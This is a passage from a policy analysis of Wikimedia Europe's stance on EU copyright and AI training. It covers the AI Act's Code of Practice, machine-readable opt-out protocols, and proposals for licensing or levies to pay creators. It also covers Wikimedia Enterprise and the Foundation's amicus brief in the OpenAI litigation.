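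For books, a list of ISBNs would come close to the item-by-item disclosure that Wikimedia Europe had opposed in the 2023 statement, although the report did not mention this. The identifiers would also miss most of the web, since blog posts and Wikipedia articles have no ISBNs. The Commission's template relies on datasets and domains instead.

### The Code of Practice

The Act lets providers show compliance through a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders. The Code was due by 2 May 2025 but came out on 10 July, after several stakeholders objected, according to COMMUNIA's *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). Signatories promise to use crawlers that follow robots.txt and to respect other suitable machine-readable opt-outs.

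Wikimedia Europe followed the drafting of the Code from a distance. In March 2025, Dimi and Michele were unsure whether large parts of the industry would ever adopt it. They noted a draft clause asking developers to make reasonable efforts not to crawl websites that infringe copyright on a commercial scale, but did not say whether they thought it was a good idea.

In April, Wikimedia Europe reported that the draft was under heavy pressure from the US government and many technology companies. It wrote that the exercise "doesn't affect us immediately and directly" but would have effects, because AI changes how people gather and share information. It was more concerned that the Wikimedia movement had no "coherent and shared view" to offer the officials and partners who kept asking it about AI.

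When the final Code appeared, Dimi and Michele noted its commitment on machine-readable opt-outs and wrote that it had "nothing specific" on infringing outputs beyond proportionate technical safeguards. They referred readers to COMMUNIA's "excellent assessment". They also wrongly called the Code a delegated act, a binding type of EU measure.

Their doubts about uptake were mostly misplaced. By July, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the German company Aleph Alpha had agreed to sign, while Meta had refused. Bruegel wrote in September that most major developers had signed, except Meta and xAI. It attributed the high uptake partly to vague wording that leaves the AI Office a lot of discretion, so the uptake is not necessarily good for rightsholders.

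### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office gained effective enforcement powers only a year later. It supervises all providers, including those that refused to sign the Code, and will check whether their summaries follow the template. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission (2025). Some of the models that prompted Parliament's amendment in 2023 may therefore be obsolete before anyone can demand a summary for them.

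### The search for an agreed opt-out

The Code refers to other machine-readable opt-outs without settling which ones count. In December 2025, the Commission opened a consultation to identify technically workable protocols that rightsholders already use widely. Stakeholders would agree on a list in workshops, and the Commission would publish it and review it at least every two years, according to SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights* (2025).

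The consultation covered seven protocols and revealed strong disagreement, according to *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We*, a summary by CEPIC, an association of picture agencies. The Commission delayed the second workshop after more disagreement at the first in June 2026, according to *Copyright & AI* (2026) from the Disruptive Competition Project, a technology-industry blog. The blog also complains that the Commission kept the industry's trade associations out of the workshops.

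Wikimedia Europe argues that only robots.txt is mature enough to use on the whole web. TDMRep, a rival protocol from French publishers, lets a website reserve mining rights in a separate file. A site could use that file to forbid mining while its robots.txt allows OpenAI's crawler, and the developer would not know which instruction to follow. Another protocol, CAWG, attaches the reservation to an individual image as metadata, but platforms routinely strip metadata when they compress files.

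The industry has an obvious interest in obeying fewer signals, though these technical objections seem reasonable. But robots.txt applies only to the site that hosts it, not to the duplicates elsewhere on the web that Lucchi's study mentions.

A study for the Commission suggests an EU registry to address this problem. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study*, the registry would store digital fingerprints calculated from the works, so a crawler could identify a picture even after someone renamed or reformatted it. An ISBN, by contrast, identifies one edition of a book. The registry would not establish who owns a work, so it would not settle whether a platform may opt out for its contributors.

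Wikimedia Europe does not appear to have answered the consultation, although it was open to civil society organisations until 23 January 2026 (CMS, *AI Training vs Copyright*, 2026). Its January monitoring report covers submissions on geo-blocking, open-source technology and European research policy, and its February report (2026) adds one on data protection and public-sector data. Neither mentions opt-out protocols. The reports may not list every submission, but they usually do, so an unreported answer seems unlikely.

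Some of its allies have been more active. Open Future (2026) submitted a response in January. In October, Creative Commons complained in *Key Issues* (2026), prepared for a separate consultation on copyright, that there was still no agreed standard and that developers did not respect existing tools such as robots.txt. It called for a standard and an EU registry of opt-outs. Its first complaint was legal uncertainty about the scope of the mining exceptions, which it had praised for their legal certainty in the joint statement three years earlier.

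## How does Wikimedia Europe weigh open access against payment for creators?

Wikimedia Europe has not worked out a position on whether AI developers should pay creators. Its known comments on the question are two short passages in monitoring reports, both about a European Parliament report on copyright and generative AI. They suggest that it objects more to new intellectual property rights than to payment. Its allies COMMUNIA and Open Future want a levy on commercial AI, with some of the money going to projects like Wikipedia.

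### What creators are asking for

The European Writers' Council represents 250,000 writers and translators through 53 organisations. In its *Feedback of the EWC on the Draft Report* (2025), it argues that developers took books without asking or paying, often from pirate sites, and used them to build products that now compete with the authors. It says that writers, translators and illustrators have already lost contracts, and that AI-generated books are undercutting human-written ones on price.

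The council also rejects the opt-out. It thinks developers should have to ask permission first, and it doubts that opting out works for books, because a printed novel has no robots.txt file and a watermark doesn't help once someone has scanned the pages. The council says many titles in the pirated collections at issue in lawsuits against Meta and OpenAI carried an opt-out, but it doubts that the developers removed those titles. Opting out now also doesn't get authors paid for books that developers have already used.

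The European Parliament later accepted much of this. In its report, it called opt-out systems "often impractical", said there was evidence of widespread copyright violations by AI providers, and warned that cheap AI output could lead creators to give up.

Many authors do not want the money, though. In the council's surveys, more than half of its members claimed the right to refuse any AI use on any terms, and only about 15% were willing to license their work, under strict conditions. The council offers the surveys on request, so it is hard to judge how representative they are. If they are roughly accurate, a payment scheme that removed the right to refuse would disappoint most of the people it was meant to help.

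Payment for copying would also fail to address part of the complaint about competition. A translator can lose work to a model trained entirely on public-domain and licensed text, and would get nothing from a fee for copying other people's books. The council partly recognises this by separating remuneration for using works to build a system from compensation for the damage the system's output does.

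### What the remedies would cost

Under individual licensing, a developer negotiates with each author or publisher, who can refuse. The council considers a five-figure sum the minimum for using one title once. Even at €10,000 per title, a training set of 10,000 books would cost €100 million, and Wikimedia Europe's entire 2025 budget would pay for 80 books. Large companies could afford some of these licences, but a university or small open-source developer would probably have to do without recent books.

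Extended collective licensing would replace thousands of negotiations with one contract, which would also cover authors outside the collecting society unless they withdrew. This would be cheaper to administer, but small developers would still have to pay the fee. Wikipedia's volunteers are authors too, so unless the scheme excluded freely licensed text, a society could charge for articles the volunteers had given away.

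Under statutory remuneration, the law sets a payment and the author loses the right to refuse. The Writers' Council rejects compulsory licences for that reason. The cost to a free-knowledge project would depend on the formula. A non-profit would pay as much as a company if the fee were charged for each work copied, but not if it were based on income.

Lawmakers could instead put a levy on AI services. If they based it on revenue, a project that gave its model away would pay nothing and a start-up would pay little until it had customers. A levy on each answer would be much harder on a free public chatbot with many users and no income.

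Wikimedia itself would rarely have to pay creators. In their November report, Dimi and Michele (2023) wrote that Wikimedia doesn't develop foundation models and that they expected no direct and immediate effects from the AI Act. A badly designed payment scheme would mostly harm Wikimedia indirectly, for example by leaving volunteers with fewer open models to use.

### The Parliament's report, from draft to reply

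In a draft published in July 2025, Axel Voss, a German centre-right member of Parliament, argued that the mining exceptions did not yet cover generative AI training and suggested extending them, with an opt-out. According to Dimi and Michele, he also suggested a levy or licensing scheme for AI outputs that infringe intellectual property rights. Infringing output is an odd target for a levy, since rightsholders can already sue over it. A levy might spare them the lawsuit, but someone would still have to decide which outputs infringed.

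Three points stood out to Dimi and Michele: the levy, Voss's claim about the exceptions, and his view that AI-generated content should stay outside copyright. Their only verdict was "We like some parts of the above and are watching this", followed by a smiley. They did not say which parts. Keeping AI output in the public domain seems the most likely, but they may also have meant the levy.

The legal affairs committee adopted a heavily amended version of the report in January 2026. AFP's *EU lawmakers want AI to pay for using copyrighted work* (2026) presented it mainly as a demand for payment. Parliament adopted the report on 10 March without further amendments, according to COMMUNIA's *Parliament adopts INI report on AI and copyright*.

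The levy had disappeared by then. Parliament now wanted voluntary licences, individual or collective, with rightsholders free to refuse and to set their price. It asked the Commission to look for a way to pay for past uses, but opposed letting developers buy a global training licence for a flat fee. It wanted developers to get express consent from press and news media rightsholders for uses beyond training, such as retrieval. It also suggested extending press publishers' existing separate right, along with related rights for broadcasters, to cover such uses.

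Wikimedia Europe was probably referring to the proposal on press and broadcasting rights when it wrote in January that the "potpourri" included calls for fairer remuneration, "potentially through additional layers of rights". It put only the recognition of the mining exceptions "on the plus side", which implies that it did not welcome the extra rights. That would fit the scepticism it expressed in 2025 about extending intellectual property rights. But it did not say in that passage whether it would accept a licence fee or a levy, or who should receive the money.

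The gain was also smaller than Wikimedia Europe suggested. Parliament dropped Voss's claim that the exceptions do not cover training, and its recommendations on opting out of training are consistent with the view that Article 4 applies. But Parliament never says outright that the exceptions cover training. In its first recommendation, it notes "ambiguities" in how the directive applies and asks for swift clarification.

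Parliament made one request that was directly useful to Wikimedia, asking the Commission to assess whether the current rules adequately address the sustainability of public resources such as online encyclopaedias, libraries and archives. The Commission's reply, *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution*, does not mention encyclopaedias or a levy. The Commission promises to explore measures that would make licences easier to conclude and pay rightsholders in a way that respects the market value of their work. It also promises to look at the enforcement of their rights and the effect of the mining exceptions. Parliament made its request in an own-initiative report, which cannot oblige the Commission to do more.

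### Why Wikimedia Europe's allies distrust licensing

COMMUNIA called the adopted report incoherent. It was most worried about the passages on news, in which Parliament wants rightsholders to have "full control" over AI uses of their content. COMMUNIA argued that this could take news out of the text-and-data-mining exceptions altogether and severely restrict training on publicly available information.

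Open Future's *Copyright, AI, and the Limits of Voluntary Licensing* (2026), by Paul Keller, explains further why voluntary licensing is unlikely to work. Rightsholders can already negotiate collectively with AI developers, but they have few large agreements because developers can train on public web pages at little legal risk and so have little reason to pay. Where a licensing market develops, Keller expects the largest and best-organised rightsholders to benefit, while individual creators and public-interest projects get nothing.

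Keller instead proposes a levy on the revenue of deployed AI services. Developers earn money from selling a service rather than from copying pages, and a levy doesn't require anyone to trace which works went into which model. Some of the proceeds would fund commons-based projects and public AI infrastructure.

The diagnosis is convincing, but creators have reasons to be wary of the proposed levy. It would give a novelist no more power to refuse than the current opt-out does, and the novelist would have to share the proceeds with archives, broadcasters and Wikipedia. Keller does not say how to divide the money, which may be the hardest part. A simple levy on revenue would also charge a company that had already paid for every work it used, unless lawmakers allowed a deduction.

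### What happens to Wikipedia's licence conditions

Wikipedia's volunteer authors publish under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone reuse their text, even commercially, as long as the reuser gives credit and shares any adaptation on the same terms. Luth (2024), in *The Use of Wikipedia, Wikimedia, and Open Access Content for Artificial Intelligence*, explains how the CDSM Directive affects these conditions. Luth works for Wikimedia Sverige, the Swedish chapter.

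A developer needs a licence only for acts that the law doesn't already allow, so a mining exception takes precedence over the licence where it applies. Neither Article 3 nor Article 4 requires credit. If Wikipedia's volunteers have not opted out, a company can therefore train on their work under Article 4 without naming them or releasing its model under their licence.

The licence conditions matter again when the exceptions do not apply and the developer reproduces or adapts the text. Luth's example is a model that translates a protected work without crediting the original. The conditions also matter to developers who choose not to rely on an exception, such as the Dutch GPT-NL team, which had concerns about the share-alike condition and left Wikipedia out of its training data.

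Wikimedia Europe's reading of the law therefore disadvantages its own movement, because the more the exceptions cover, the less its volunteers' licence conditions apply. Luth discusses a proposal by Kacper Szkalej and Martin Senftleben in which volunteers would opt out by reserving their rights under Article 4, then permit training only by developers who agree to share alike. However, it is unclear who could do this on behalf of all the volunteers.

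Credit is the closest thing to payment that Wikipedia's authors receive. It brings readers to the site, and some of them become editors or donors. Luth describes a possible "death spiral" in which AI products use Wikipedia without credit, fewer people visit, and the articles and eventually the models get worse. Copyhype's *Will Fair Use Undermine the Open Web* (2026) reports that human page views of the English edition were 8% lower in late 2025 than a year earlier. The drop is consistent with the theory, but the figure alone doesn't show how much of the drop AI caused.

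### Charging for the servers

The Wikimedia Foundation already charges AI companies for a service called Wikimedia Enterprise. The service offers daily snapshots, a live stream of edits, technical support and far more data requests than the free plans, according to *Wikimedia Foundation strikes deals with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity*. The content remains free to reuse, including commercially.

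The Foundation says that bots associated with AI training generate nearly a third of its most bandwidth-intensive traffic. Copyhype quotes the Foundation's chief executive, Bernadette Meehan: "There is a literal dollar cost to that behavior." According to COMMUNIA's *Submission to the Call for Evidence* (2026), the Foundation has invested in extra infrastructure and now blocks or slows billions of automated requests that break its policies.

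The Foundation can charge for this and still defend exceptions that let developers copy for free, because the fee is for using its servers rather than for copying. A developer that gets Wikipedia's text from someone else's archive, without contacting those servers, owes the Foundation nothing. The directive makes a similar distinction in Article 3, which requires a website to let researchers mine its content but allows it to protect its network from overload.

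The distinction gets weaker if the price rises well above the cost of the service. The terms of Enterprise's paid plans are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether Microsoft pays for bandwidth and support or for what Wikipedia is worth to it. A novelist could reply that writing isn't free either. Wikimedia's best answer is that its volunteers agreed to free reuse and the novelist didn't, but that supports the novelist's claim that developers should have asked.

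The Enterprise contracts are the Foundation's, and Wikimedia Europe may not share every judgement behind them.

### The Foundation's brief in New York

The Foundation has also tried to separate the uses it accepts from those it doesn't. On 29 October 2026 it asked to file a brief in the US copyright litigation that includes the New York Times case against OpenAI and Microsoft. Rijo (2026), in *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use*, reports that the Foundation considers training the models behind ChatGPT likely fair use, but not retrieval. On that view, a chatbot that built its answers from copied Wikipedia passages would have to follow the licence's attribution and share-alike terms.

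The Foundation also argues that copying a page from a website should not by itself count as a copyright "use", whereas the publishers want the court to hold OpenAI liable at the copying stage. Judge Sidney Stein approved the filing of 56 outside briefs on 6 November, and the Foundation's brief supports neither side (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*).

The argument suits Wikipedia well because training on its text does it limited harm, while a chatbot that answers from a fresh copy of an article can replace a visit to the site. It suits novelists much less, because they object to training itself. Advocate General Szpunar makes a similar distinction in the Like Company case, but the Foundation's argument is about fair use, a doctrine EU law does not have.

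The view that retrieval is not fair use is also hard to reconcile with what Wikimedia's European allies have said. Under that view, a chatbot needs permission to copy a newspaper's articles into its answers. Open Future criticised the European Parliament for proposing much the same thing, calling a requirement of explicit consent for retrieval "an exclusive right in all but name". Wikimedia Europe has not said which position it agrees with.

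### The 2026 review of the directive

In May 2026 the European Commission invited evidence on how the CDSM Directive is working and on possible targeted changes to EU copyright law (*Commission seeks views for the review of EU copyright rules*, 2026). The Authors' Rights Initiative's *Report on the review of the 2019 EU rules on copyright* (2026) counts 432 organisations that replied by the 25 June deadline. Press publishers were among them, and their association, News Media Europe, argues in its *Call for Evidence* (2026) that independent journalism depends on publishers regaining control.

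Wikimedia Europe does not appear to have published its own reply, though one could be among the 432, so there is no public record of what it would ask the Commission to change.

COMMUNIA did reply, and it backed Drabczyk and Tarkowski's request for EU law to confirm that both mining exceptions cover AI training. It also proposed an "information ecosystem fund", financed by a levy or similar contribution from commercial AI systems in the EU that were trained on publicly available information. Recipients would include heritage institutions, scientific repositories and public-interest knowledge projects, and COMMUNIA used Wikimedia's crawler costs as its main example. In a shorter summary, *Our response to the Commission's call for evidence* (2026), COMMUNIA asked the Commission only to explore such mechanisms.

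This is no longer a charge for server use, since a company would pay even if its crawlers had never visited Wikipedia. COMMUNIA says the aim is to maintain the resources that AI depends on, not to compensate for individual acts of copying. But it wants payment because AI companies profit from other people's work, which is close to the writers' argument.

Wikimedia Europe could support the fund and remain sceptical about intellectual property, because a levy need not create a new right to forbid copying. Its membership of COMMUNIA makes such support plausible but does not commit it to the proposal. The wider Wikimedia movement was still discussing its response to AI in July 2026, when Open Future published *Wikimedia, the commons and the new AI knowledge loop* (2026), the first of three papers meant to start that conversation.
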